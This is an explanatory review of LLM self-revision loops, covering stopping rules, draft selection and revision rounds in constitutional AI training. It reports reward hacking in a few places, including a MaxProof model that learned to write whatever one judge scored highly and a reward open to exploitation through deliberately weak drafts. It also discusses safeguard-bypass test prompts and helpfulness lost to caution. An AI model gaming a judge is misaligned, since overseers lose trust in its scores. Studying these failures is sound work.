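The original constitutional model also used stock phrases, but its developers do not attribute them to revision. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model could tell users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most harmful prompts. When asked whether white people are superior, it rejected the idea at length and then assured the user of their own worth.

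The team attributes this to over-training in the reinforcement learning stage, which follows training on the model's revisions. A preference model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a reassuring sentence raises the score on most harmful prompts, the model learns to add it everywhere. A revision loop could produce the same result if its critic always approved of such a sentence, but these phrases are not evidence that revision loops do this.

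Bai and colleagues tried several remedies in this stage. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or exaggerated answers, and used 16 principles instead of one when comparing answers. They also trained the preference model on probabilities instead of absolute verdicts. When the judging model reasoned step by step, it became almost certain of every choice, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The answers seemed better and more varied when the researchers read them, but they did not measure diversity.

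### Attempts to keep outputs varied

The simplest way to counter templated outputs during revision is to vary the principles. Bai and colleagues drew one of 16 principles at random for each revision. They write in a figure caption that using more principles made the revisions more diverse, but in the main text they say only that they expected this and had not studied it quantitatively, so the evidence is weak. Many of the principles were also quite similar, and Zhang's random choice of principles did not prevent the repeated emojis.

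Asking for variety helps more with strong models. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) tested this on newly written teaching materials, including mathematics problems. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the request lowered Self-BLEU, a measure of similarity between texts, by 33.6% on average, but their texts were still 66.2% more alike than human ones by that measure. Some of the gain was superficial, since masking the details that vary from problem to problem removed 25% to 51% of the improvement in mathematics. For open models, the request had no significant effect on Self-BLEU.

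Human editing removes only part of the similarity between AI-written texts. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI-written text to match their own style. Their edited texts were closer to their own style than to other people's, but resembled one another more than they resembled the participants' own unassisted writing. Participants evidently changed different things but left many of the same AI features in place.

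Revision loops with several models can limit what each model sees. In *LLM Review* (2026), models write stories, comment on one another's first drafts and revise their own without seeing the others' revisions. This should keep them from copying the same improvements, though it can't remove habits that all the models share.

*DIVE* (2025) examines repeated training, comparing an ordinary self-improvement method with one designed to preserve variety. The second method produced more diverse outputs on six measures in every iteration, and its advantage grew over time. But greater variety can come with lower quality. In the teaching study, further training made small models' outputs more diverse, but only 76% of the mathematics problems written by one trained version of Llama 3.1 8B were solvable.

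## How pipelines decide when to stop revising

A stopping rule has to determine both when the loop ends and which draft it returns. Simple loops combine these decisions by returning the last draft. In Yan and Xu's example, GPT-3.5 made 24 correctly in one round and lost the answer in the next. The loop could still have returned the correct answer if it had kept every draft and had some way to pick the right one. Ending a loop early saves money and prevents later rounds from making the answer worse. If a round has already made it worse, choosing a better draft from an earlier round can recover the loss.

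Some pipelines also choose which draft the next round starts from. If a pipeline rejects a bad revision and goes back to the previous draft, that changes every later draft too.

A deployed pipeline has no correct answer to check against, so it cannot use correctness to decide when to stop revising. Comparing ECR with EIR can show whether another round would help on average, but not which individual answers to revise. Pipelines therefore need stopping rules that work on a single trajectory.

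### Fixed caps

The simplest rule is a cap on the number of rounds. Loomflow's *SelfRefine*, a software component for building revision loops, has a default cap of three. A cap guarantees that the loop ends, so pipelines with more elaborate rules usually also keep one. But the cap is the same whatever the text looks like, so the loop can keep revising a finished answer or stop before the answer is finished.

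The best cap on revision rounds depends on the model and the task. In *CyberCorrect*, Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) had GPT-4 diagnose and repair its answers to 440 reasoning problems. Accuracy was 58.4% without correction, 73.4% with a cap of one round, 78.2% with two, 79.8% with three and 79.6% with four.

Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, found no such benefit. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B answered HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several passages, and another criticised each draft. A third scored the drafts from 0 to 1 on qualities such as relevance and faithfulness to the passages. Shrivastava generated six drafts for each of 60 test questions and applied every stopping rule to the same drafts, so the differences between rules don't come from chance variation in the writing.

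| Rule | Average number of drafts | Tokens, compared with six drafts | Score, compared with the sixth draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Stop after three drafts | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Stop when the meaning hardly changes twice in a row | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Stop when the critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Combine these signals with the judge's score | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
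| Return the draft with the highest score | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

Only choosing the highest-scoring draft did better than returning the first draft, which also used the least compute. The first draft's 0.030 advantage over the sixth could be chance, but the results showed no sign that revision helped. HotpotQA may be an unusually poor task for revision because its short answers often need only one draft.

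### The model's own verdict

A loop can also end when the model's critique lists nothing to change. Loomflow's component stops early if a critique contains the phrase "no issues". A program that only searches for those words would also stop at "no issues with the introduction, but the conclusion is wrong", so a separate yes/no field is safer.

The larger problem is that the model's verdict on whether to stop is unreliable. In Shrivastava's experiment, every run reached the cap because the critic never approved a draft before then. The models that Wang-Lin and colleagues tested also reported bugs in correct programs, even though they could reply "None". Models can also stop too soon. Most did in RefineBench, where even the best model passed less than a third of the problems.

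Liu and Meng tested an adaptive rule that uses the model's stated confidence. It stopped harmful rounds, but asking the model for its confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. Ordinary revision lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 6.2 points, so the rule could still be an improvement for a similar model. But according to *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, GPT-5 lost only 1.8 points from revision, so a rule that lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points would do more harm than the rounds it prevented. Keeping the first answer would have avoided both kinds of loss for either model. Asking for confidence in a separate request, after the answer is fixed, might also avoid the loss caused by asking.

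### Text that has stopped changing

Shrivastava's main proposal is to stop when the meaning of the drafts has settled, which it defines as a cosine distance between successive drafts that stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. Requiring two rounds guards against stopping after one unusually small change, which is a risk because the distances fell steadily in only about 5% of trajectories.

This rule used 38% fewer tokens than writing six drafts and lowered the average score by 0.004. That drop could be due to chance, but the judge's scores varied so much that the test couldn't rule out a loss of more than 0.02.

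A cap of three drafts saved even more, 53%, with no measurable loss. The distance rule can never save more than this cap, because it needs three drafts to calculate two distances. It also behaved rather like a cap, since 80% of the distances were below the threshold. The rule would be more useful on a mix of tasks where some drafts settle quickly and others need many rounds.

One of Shrivastava's examples shows that the distance can be small even when an answer grows much longer. The question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, and the correct answer was no. Over four drafts, the answer grew from 16 words to 82, 110 and 162. The last two distances were 0.027 and 0.007, so the rule stopped at the fourth draft, which was nearly 50% longer than the third but, by this measure, barely different in meaning.

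Edit distance would have detected the growth, but it can miss small edits that change a result, as when Gemini changed l − k + 1 to l − k in a program. Using both measures would catch more changes, but it wouldn't show whether the text was right once it stopped changing. A rule that stops after two unchanged rounds would have accepted more than half of the failed word-count trajectories that Jiang and colleagues recorded.

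If a text alternates between two clearly different versions, a pipeline that stops only when a draft is close to the previous one will run until it reaches its round limit. Comparing each draft with the one from two rounds earlier detects this cycle. CyberCorrect makes this comparison on final answers. When an answer reappears after a different one, CyberCorrect ends the loop and outputs the version with the lowest estimated error.

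### Score thresholds and the best draft so far

A judge's score can end the loop, choose which draft to return, or both. *CRAFTER*, a system for drawing scientific figures, uses the score for both. Its critic scores each figure on six dimensions, and the system returns the first figure immediately if it meets the thresholds on the most important dimensions. Otherwise, the loop runs for up to three rounds and returns the highest-scoring version. A bad last round therefore can't replace a better earlier figure, as long as the critic scores the better one higher.

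Stopping rules that use a model's scores of its own drafts depend on those scores being accurate, and often they aren't. GPT-4 gave its third Yoruba translation a perfect score although the facts were still reversed. Any score threshold would have accepted that translation, and a rule that returned the highest-scoring draft would also have chosen it.

CyberCorrect uses changes in a score instead of a fixed threshold. Its error score combines how much five separate solutions disagree, how unsure the model says it is about each step, and whether each step follows from the one before. The score runs from 0 to 1, with lower values being better. If sₜ is the score after round t, the main rules are:

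Stop and return the latest draft if |sₜ − sₜ₋₁| < 0.05

Go back to the previous draft if sₜ > sₜ₋₁ + 0.1

The stopping condition depends only on the change in the score. If the error score falls from 0.80 to 0.78, the loop ends and returns a draft that its own detector still scores as bad. It would be safer to keep revising such a draft, start again or report failure.

Rolling back after a bad round seemed to help. Without this step, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.1%, or about 12 problems out of 440. Without the component that decides when to stop, it fell to 76.7%. Wu, Liu and Shu also report that the share of tasks with a harmful revision rose from 8.2% to 15.6% without rollback. They counted a revision as harmful when their own error score rose, so accuracy is the better evidence.

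The error score was reasonably good on these problems. On a sample of 100, its correlation with human ratings of severity was 0.71, and the detector wrongly flagged 8.8% of the error-free tasks. But GPT-4 had generated the problems, most of them with one deliberate error of a known type, and such errors are probably easier to detect than those in ordinary answers. The method also used 14.7 model calls per problem, compared with 3.8 for Self-Refine. A version that relied only on disagreement between solutions reached 77.9% with 7.3 calls, so about half of the full method's calls went toward the last two points.

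Judging every draft can use more tokens than stopping early saves. When Shrivastava added the judge's score to the stopping rule, the loop ended after an average of 2.4 drafts but used 129% more tokens than writing all six. Quality did not improve, even though the judge was given the correct answer, which a judge in a deployed pipeline would not have.

Returning the highest-scoring draft raised the average score by 0.115, and Shrivastava concludes that finding the best draft is the main unsolved problem. The potential gain is probably smaller, because the same noisy scores were used both to choose the draft and to measure its quality. If all six drafts were equally good and their scores differed only by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.09, the highest score would still be about 0.11 above the average. Scoring the chosen draft with a second judge, not used to choose it, would give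 a fairer estimate.

### Making each revision beat the unchanged draft

Another approach is to keep the current draft unless a revision proves better. *The ART of LLM Refinement* describes an early version with two steps. First, a smaller, separately trained model generates questions to determine whether an answer needs revision. The pipeline then ranks the old and new answers to choose which one to trust.

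Autoreason, a method by SHL0MS and Hermes Agent, repeats such a comparison in every round. A critic lists problems with the current draft, a second model call writes a revision, and a third combines the two drafts. Three judges then rank the unchanged draft, the revision and the combination without knowing which is which. A draft gets three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. The unchanged draft wins ties, and the loop ends when it wins two rounds in a row.

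SHL0MS and Hermes Agent used 17 trajectories to compare how many wins a draft should need before revision stops. After a draft's first win, a later version still replaced it in 94% of them. Requiring two wins ended every loop, after 3.9 rounds on average. When three wins were required, 24% of the loops ran until their cap, and when four were required, 47% did.

A later replacement isn't necessarily an improvement. In one run, the unchanged draft won its second straight comparison in round 15, but the team let the loop continue. Six of seven judges later preferred the round 15 version to the round 25 version. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that waiting for more consecutive wins before stopping can make the result worse as well as more expensive.

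On five writing tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, the method averaged 27.8 out of 35 points in the final rankings, compared with 22.4 for the best simple loop, and won three of the tasks. With the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, every judge ranked the method first on three tasks, while the simple loops made the text worse than the first draft. However, AI judges both controlled the loop and ranked the results, so a shared preference could affect both.

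The rule worked much less well with the stronger Sonnet 4.6, which kept producing alternatives that the judges preferred. Requiring a new version to win by at least two points ended the loop after 15 rounds, but the final text ranked fifth of seven. With a strict word limit, the loop on a 500-word pitch stopped after 10 rounds and its text ranked first, but five runs on a policy with a similar limit all reached the cap of 25 rounds.

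The comparison also requires many more model calls than the simple loops. Each round takes about six, and a typical task took 60 to 150, compared with about 15 for the simple loops. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the number of rounds from about 15 to 5 on one task and from 12 to 8 on another, so needing fewer rounds may partly offset the extra computation for better judging.

### Several passes from a verifier

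A pipeline for mathematical proofs can require a draft to pass several checks before accepting it. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a pipeline that used this rule on problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A model wrote a solution and improved it once. The same model, with a different prompt, then acted as a verifier and listed errors and gaps for the next revision. The pipeline accepted a proof only if it passed the verifier five times, and rejected it if serious problems persisted over many rounds.

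Rejection lets the pipeline return no answer when every draft is bad. Without that option, it would have to return a bad draft.

Suppose the verifier passes a wrong proof with probability a and a correct proof with probability b, and that its checks are independent. The chances of passing all five checks are:

Wrong proof: a⁵

Correct proof: b⁵

If wrong proofs have a 30% chance of passing each check independently and correct proofs have a 90% chance, only 0.2% of wrong proofs would pass all five checks, but 41% of correct proofs would fail at least one. Those correct proofs would go back for revision, which could damage them. To reduce this risk, Huang and Yang's pipeline has an optional step that reviews the errors the verifier reports and removes false ones. The model writing the proof can also reject a reported error and clarify the proof instead of changing the argument.

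Repeated checks are less useful when the errors aren't independent. If a verifier overlooks the same flaw every time, a proof with that flaw will pass five checks as easily as one. Huang and Yang report that their verifier seldom missed critical errors and that a few more runs would very likely catch any it did miss. This is their impression from long use, as they did not measure the verifier's error rate.

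The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5). The same models scored between 21.4% and 38.1% when they generated 32 solutions and picked the best. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the five-pass rule, because the pipeline also used different prompts, many revisions and repeated runs.

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) rejected a proof if any one of several checks found an error. This caught more wrong proofs as the number of checks grew, while a majority vote made almost no difference, probably because only a few checks detect a subtle error and the rest outvote them.

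The rule works best with a strong verifier. Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed the verifier's rejections of proofs that the dataset listed as correct. With GPT-5, 9 of 20 rejections were for a critical error that the human graders had missed, another 9 were for minor problems, and 2 were baseless. With the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 13 of 15 were baseless. The open models that Samanta and colleagues tested under such a rule had the same weakness.

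In *MaxProof*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate checking proofs from choosing the final one. Their system revises a population of proofs, guided by a verifier's assessments, then selects one through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. It scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 Olympiad and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 US Olympiad. The team distrusts single judges because, in an earlier training run, a model learned to write whatever one judge scored highly. Its proofs grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and more than 80% followed the same template. The team concluded that the judge's score could rise substantially while the proofs got no better. This happened through training, but a revision loop that keeps only what one judge scores highly creates a similar incentive.

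### Training the model to choose

Developers can train a model to decide for itself whether to revise, instead of adding an external rule. Some principle-based training uses a special token for this choice. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a method they call PASR to train two Qwen models to revise parts of their reasoning while still working on an answer, so there were no separate rounds to stop.

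During training, a judge compared each answer with several answers that the model had written without revising. If r is the score of the new answer, r̄ the average score of the others and ζ a small margin, the reward for revising was:

+1 if r > r̄ + ζ

−1 if r < r̄ − ζ

−0.5 if the difference was within the margin

The last line penalises needless revision, because a model rewarded for every revision would learn to revise everything. When Han and colleagues tried such a reward with Qwen2.5-7B, the model's average score on ten tasks was 56.2, almost the same as before training (55.9). With the full method, it was 61.7.

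Training raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 60.9 to 69.1, and the model used 41.6% fewer tokens than in its standard answers. Instructing the models to revise as they worked, without this training, lowered the averages to 51.4 for Qwen3-8B and 40.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. The ability to revise usefully therefore came from training rather than the prompt. The training rewarded accuracy and format as well as the choice of when to revise, so a model trained only on accuracy and format would show how much of the gain came from that choice.

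Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with these averages. In a sample of 384 questions, the untrained model got 267 wrong, and the trained model reportedly corrected 235 of them while changing few of the right answers. That would raise accuracy from about 30% to 90%, a much larger gain than on any of the ten tasks. The sample was probably unrepresentative, so the benchmark averages are a better guide.

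### Five drafts under different rules

The following made-up trajectory shows how the choice of stopping rule affects the result. The judge scores each draft out of 10, and the change is the edit distance from the previous draft.

| Draft | Correct? | Judge's score | Change | Model's own critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 5 | – | Finds a fault |
| 1 | Yes | 7 | 30% | Finds a fault |
| 2 | Yes | 6 | 12% | Finds a fault |
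| 3 | No | 8 | 1% | Finds no fault |
| 4 | No | 7 | 1% | Finds no fault |

| Rule | Loop ends after | Draft returned | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of one round, return the last draft | Round 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Cap of four rounds, return the last draft | Round 4 | 4 | No |
| Stop when the model finds no fault | Round 3 | 3 | No |
| Stop at a score of 7 or more | Round 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Stop at a score of 8 or more | Round 3 | 3 | No |
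| Stop after two changes in a row below 2% | Round 4 | 4 | No |
| Cap of four rounds, return the highest score | Round 4 | 3 | No |
| Stop when the score falls, return the previous draft | Round 2 | 1 | Yes |

The other rules can't simply be applied to this record, because they could change which drafts get written. If each revision had to beat the unchanged draft and the panel agreed with the judge, draft 1 would replace draft 0 and then beat draft 2. The next revision would start from draft 1, so drafts 3 and 4 would never exist. If that revision lost too, the loop would return draft 1. An accurate verifier would also accept draft 1, but one that always missed the error in draft 0 would accept draft 0 before any revision. A model trained to choose would return draft 1 only if it had learned to recognise that draft 0 was wrong and draft 1 was right.

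The small-change rule fails because the text settles after the answer has become wrong, and the rule can detect only that the text has stopped changing. The highest-score rule fails because the judge scores a wrong draft above both correct ones, and a rule based on a score can't be more reliable than the scorer. Combining the two rules doesn't necessarily help, since a pipeline that required two small changes and a score of at least 7 would still return draft 4.

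Some of the successes are also lucky. If the judge had given draft 2 a score of 7.5 instead of 6, the score would not have fallen until round 4, and the rule that returns the draft before the first fall would have returned draft 3, which is wrong.

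## How many revision rounds constitutional training data uses

Developers who revise answers to make training data usually choose one number of rounds in advance and use it for every prompt. Bai and colleagues, who introduced constitutional AI in 2022, used four rounds for each of 182,831 prompts, for a total of 731,324 revisions. Most later versions of the method use one round. The number of rounds affects the cost of the data and what the model learns, because each revision can become a training example.

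### The original procedure

Bai and colleagues started with a model that they had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. Its answers to harmful requests were therefore often harmful themselves. The supervised stage of the method had four steps:

1. The model answered a prompt written to elicit harm. In one example, a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app.
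2. A program drew one of 16 principles at random. Each principle consisted of a request for a critique and a matching request for a revision. In the example, the model had to identify ways in which its answer was harmful, and it wrote that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy.
3. The model rewrote the answer to remove the harmful content. It now advised against the hacking and warned of legal trouble.
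4. The revision replaced the first answer, and steps 2 and 3 ran again with a newly drawn principle, until there were four revisions.

If pₜ is the principle drawn for a round, the loop is:

fₜ = M(x, yₜ, pₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(x, yₜ, fₜ, pₜ)

Each round starts from the original prompt and the latest revision, without the earlier drafts and critiques. The input also includes five worked examples, which Bai and colleagues added because the model sometimes wrote a critique instead of a revision. In two of these examples, the critique is favorable and the revision repeats the answer word for word. This gives the model some indication that it can leave a good answer unchanged.

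Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the prompts while trying to get a model to say harmful things, and a model generated the other 140,335. Each prompt required a first answer, four critiques and four revisions, which comes to about 1.65 million texts across all the prompts.

Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions to produce SL-CAI. To keep it helpful, they also trained it on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts, with two answers per prompt. Human raters found SL-CAI less harmful than the original helpful model, but more harmful than a model trained on human feedback about both helpfulness and harm.

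The reinforcement learning stage brought a large further improvement, and it did not use the revisions. SL-CAI generated two new answers to each prompt, and another model picked the less harmful one. The revisions mainly gave this stage a better starting point, so that it would need less exploration and training. The number of revision rounds therefore probably matters less to the finished model than it would if training ended with SL-CAI.

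### Final revisions or revisions from every round

*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* describes its training data in two conflicting ways. In the introduction, Bai and colleagues write that they trained on the final revisions, but in the method section they write that they used the revisions from all steps. The second description is probably accurate, because they also trained a series of models called SL-CAI-n, each on the revisions up to and including the n-th, for n from 1 to 4.

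The difference is large. If the helpful answers stay the same, the two descriptions imply these mixtures:

| Revisions used | Number of revisions | Number of helpful answers | Revisions as a share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final revision only | 182,831 | 270,592 | 40% |
| All four revisions | 731,324 | 270,592 | 73% |

If the model trains on all four revisions, it learns from several answers to the same prompt, some nearly identical. The data also includes any first revision that was still harmful, even if a later round removed the harm. But a bad fourth revision does less damage when the three earlier ones are also in the data than when it is the only answer for that prompt.

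Comparing the SL-CAI-n models could have shown whether the later rounds improve training, but the paper reports no individual results for them in the main text or appendices. The comparison would also have been hard to interpret, because SL-CAI-4 was trained on four times as many revisions as SL-CAI-1. Any difference could come from the amount of data or from the ratio of revisions to helpful answers. A cleaner test would train one model on first revisions only and another on fourth revisions only.

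### What the later rounds changed

Bai and colleagues read samples of the drafts and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Later revisions sometimes improved the answer further, but less obviously.

The team scored the drafts with three preference models, all trained on human comparisons: one for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and one for both combined. The harmlessness and combined scores rose with every revision, while the helpfulness score fell. Some loss of helpfulness is intended, because refusing to explain how to commit a burglary is less helpful to the person who asked. The loss is harder to justify in later rounds, when most of the harm has already been removed.

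Bai and colleagues warn that preference model scores become less calibrated at high values. If a model is well calibrated, the same rise in score always means the same advantage in human comparisons. The last revisions have the highest harmlessness scores, so a rise at that stage may mean a much smaller advantage. The team also suspects that its human comparisons from that period rewarded evasive answers, so a revision may have scored higher partly by engaging less with the question. This effect was probably limited, since few of the revisions the team read were evasive.

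One appendix shows all four rounds of critique and revision for the question "How can I steal from a grocery store without getting caught?" The model first gave practical advice on stealing. Its first revision advised against theft and suggested food banks. In the second critique, the model called this answer "perfect" but still reworded it. The third critique recommended pointing out that theft is illegal, which the draft already did, and the revision added a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique said that mentioning illegality might be too intense for young children, so the last revision no longer mentions the law.

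Nearly all the improvement here came in round 1, and round 4 removed relevant information. Three of the four revisions mention the law, but training on only the final revision would leave out all three. This is a single example, but Bai and colleagues report the same general pattern in their samples, where critiques were frequently inaccurate and revisions after the first made only minor improvements.

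### Why a new principle each round matters

If every round uses the same instruction, the result may settle, as toxicity did in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Drawing a new principle changes the instruction, so a draft that one principle leaves unchanged may still change under another. The draft is a fixed point of the whole loop only if all 16 principles leave it unchanged.

More rounds also make it more likely that the model will consider a particular kind of harm. The chance of drawing a given principle at least once in n rounds is:

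1 − (15/16)ⁿ

Only one of the 16 principles concerns whether an answer is suitable for young children. The chance of drawing it at least once is 6% in one round and 23% in four, and it takes 11 rounds to pass 50%. This is an argument for more rounds when each principle covers a different problem. The argument is weaker for the original list, because many of its principles are about harm in general. Using more principles also did not raise the harmlessness scores.

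The random draw also affects how hard the model looks for faults. Some critique requests are neutral questions about whether the answer is harmful, but four of the 16 call for the strongest argument that it is harmful or could be better. The chance of drawing at least one of these four is 25% in one round and 68% in four. Over four rounds, most harmless answers will therefore get at least one of them, which increases the risk that the model will invent faults and make needless changes.

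Principles can also conflict. In the grocery example, the model put more emphasis on the law after one critique and removed it after the next. The final answer depended partly on which principle came last.

### What later pipelines did

Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), a recipe for applying the method to openly available models, uses one critique and one revision. Zhang's replication with Llama 3 8B also used one round, as did *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), which compares models trained on different constitutions.

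Two other teams revised answers without training on them. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested one round of revision on four small models. Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026), in *Statutory AI*, replaced the principles with articles of the French penal code and compared one round of their method with four rounds of the original method. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained models to decide whether to revise.

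| Pipeline | Rounds per prompt | What guides a critique | Use of the first draft in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 4 | One of 16 principles | None |
| Hugging Face | 1 | Anthropic's principles | Rejected answer in preference pairs |
| Zhang | 1 | A principle from Anthropic's list | None |
| *Beyond Preferences* | 1 | One of 10 principles | None |
| Chacón Menke and Phan | 1 | A fixed request to look for harm | No training |
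| Delage and colleagues | 1 | All the legal articles chosen for a type of harm | No training |
| *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* | 0 or 1 | 8 to 15 principles together | Part of the text that the model imitates |

The figure of four rounds applies to research models from 2022 and is not evidence of how many rounds, if any, Anthropic uses to train its current Claude models.

The one-round projects show that a single revision can produce useful training data. On ten harmful prompts, Hugging Face's model avoided undesirable content every time, while a baseline model did so five times. When the prompts included an instruction designed to bypass safeguards, Hugging Face's model avoided it five times and the baseline once. The difference is encouraging, but ten prompts are far too few for a precise estimate.

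However, using only one revision round does not prevent the loss of helpfulness. Zhang's training lowered the success rate of harmful requests, but the model's average score on a conversation benchmark also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. Part of the drop may come from the model sometimes repeating pleasantries endlessly, rather than from greater caution.

In *Beyond Preferences*, the choice of principles made a large difference to how often models gave harmful answers, even though the number of rounds stayed the same. One constitution came from people's stated values and the reasons for their preferences. The other came from their preferences alone and was mostly about style, with principles such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer." On 100 harmful prompts, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of answers from the model trained with the first constitution and 37%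 from the model trained with the second. The same principles also guided a later training stage, so the difference can't be attributed to revision alone. But a developer with a constitution about style would probably gain more from better principles than from three more rounds.

Chacón Menke and Phan found that some models are poor critics of harmful answers. They removed the models' tendency to refuse, then ran one revision round on 90 harmful prompts. The two models based on Llama improved the most. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to notice the harm, and some of their critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often noticed the problem but added a warning and left the harmful content in place.

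If the first revision only added a warning to a harmful answer, a second round might fix it, since the harmful text is still there to criticise. A second round is less likely to help when the model fails to detect the harm, and could even make the data worse by further improving the harmful advice.

### One round against four

Delage and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, running both methods on 1,000 prompts designed to get past safeguards. In their own method, a Gemini model first sorts each prompt into one or more of five themes, such as fraud or discrimination. The model under test then answers, criticises its answer using all the articles selected for those themes, and revises it once. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-5 judged harmful and the average time per prompt.

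| Model | Before revision | After four rounds with random principles | After one round with relevant laws | Time, four rounds and one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% | 101 s and 44 s |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% | 71 s and 32 s |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% | 151 s and 48 s |

One round with relevant principles did better than four with randomly drawn ones, and took less than half the time. But this doesn't show that one round is generally better than four, because the methods also differed in other ways. The legal method had a stricter revision prompt, which ruled out harmful content even in fiction. The test also included only prompts that fit one of the legal method's five themes, while the original principles cover a wider range of harms. To measure the effect of the number of rounds, the team would have to score the original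 method after each of its four rounds, or run the legal method for four.

The judges also gave each method a comparison score that was supposed to account for usefulness. In every case, this score and the share of harmful answers add up to exactly 100%, so the score adds no separate information about whether the safer answers were still useful.

The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that one critique can apply all the relevant principles if a developer can identify them in advance. The developer then doesn't need extra rounds just to give each principle a chance to be drawn.

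### Choosing whether to revise

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, the model revises its answer at most once. It writes a draft, considers which of the supplied principles the draft could follow better, and then writes either KEEP, which makes the draft the final answer, or REVISE, followed by a critique and one new version. All of this happens in a single output, and a user can supply a new list of principles each time.

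Training has two phases. In the first, the model being trained writes the drafts, and GPT-4.1 writes the decisions, critiques and revisions. The team discards some of the KEEP examples so that they make up only a third of the data, which encourages the model to attempt revisions. The model then learns to imitate the whole sequence, including the draft, whereas the original method trains only on the revised answers.

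The second phase is reinforcement learning. A judge compares the revision with the draft, and this part of the reward is:

+1 if the revision is better

0 if they are tied, or if the model keeps its draft

−λ if the revision is worse, where λ is a penalty of at most 1

A model could exploit this reward by writing poor drafts that are easy to improve. To prevent this, Bell, Zhang and colleagues also reward drafts that beat the untrained model's answer. They add a bonus if the draft beats that answer and the revision beats the draft.

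These rewards favour revision. Keeping a good draft earns nothing in the comparison above, and a model that keeps its draft can never earn the bonus. A needless revision that ends in a tie is penalised only if the output gets too long, and then only slightly. By contrast, the method by Han and colleagues applied a penalty of 0.5 to revisions that made no real difference.

After training, the four models with reported rates chose REVISE in 91% to 100% of cases, averaging 97%. Untrained versions, prompted to make the same choice, revised 57% of the time on average, with Qwen lowest at 21%. Many of the test prompts were designed to conflict with the principles, so frequent revision may often have been right. Still, the trained models behave more like a pipeline that always revises once than one that revises only when necessary.

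Training also seems to have improved the answers themselves. When both versions of a model chose to revise, a Claude judge preferred the trained version's answer in 55% to 83% of comparisons. The advantage was statistically clear for three of the five models. It could come from better drafts as well as better revisions, because the training rewarded both.

The trained models used about 2,150 tokens per prompt and the prompted versions about 3,490, mainly because the trained models didn't need a separate prompt for each step. But the trained models generated more text, 1,424 tokens against 805, and generated tokens usually cost more than prompt tokens. Their final answers were also about twice as long on average. The preference for them remained when the team compared answers of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain it.

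### The case for one round and for several

One round of revision requires three texts per prompt (an answer, a critique and a revision), while four rounds require nine. Bai and colleagues revised answers to 182,831 prompts four times. With the same number of texts, they could have revised answers to about 548,000 prompts once. New prompts would probably teach the model more than third and fourth revisions that differ from the second by a few words. But this depends on the supply of good prompts, and a model had already written most of the prompts they used.

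Developers can also save money by skipping the critiques, since four rounds would then require only five texts per prompt. Bai and colleagues found that critiques raised the harmlessness scores of small models' revisions but made little difference for large models. The team kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it find subtle harms.

The main argument for several rounds is that they give the model more chances to find harm it missed. Extra rounds help little if the model misses the same harm every time. Using a different principle each round can make the model less likely to miss the same harm again, while repeating a general request for less harm probably does little.

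Several rounds may also make the training answers more varied, which could help the reinforcement learning stage. The evidence for this is weak, and the four versions of the grocery answer are not very different from one another.

On this evidence, one round is the better default for training data. Further rounds make the most sense for answers that a separate check still finds harmful, or when the principles cover different problems and there are too many for one critique. This is a judgment about the extra computation and likely benefit, because Bai and colleagues did not report separate results for their SL-CAI-n models, and none of the other studies compared models that differed only in the number of revision rounds used for their training data.

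Early drafts can also serve as rejected answers. Hugging Face paired each revision with the first draft and trained the model to prefer the revision. These pairs take little extra work to make because the draft already exists and no judge has to compare the two. But in Hugging Face's small test, a model trained on both the revisions and the pairs did no better than one trained on the revisions alone.

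This is risky because nobody checks whether the revision is better than the draft. If a critique made a harmful answer more useful to a criminal, as some did in the tests by Chacón Menke and Phan, training on the pair teaches the model to prefer the more harmful version. A judge could remove such pairs, but this adds work. The model may also learn a superficial difference, such as an apology that appears in most revisions but few drafts.

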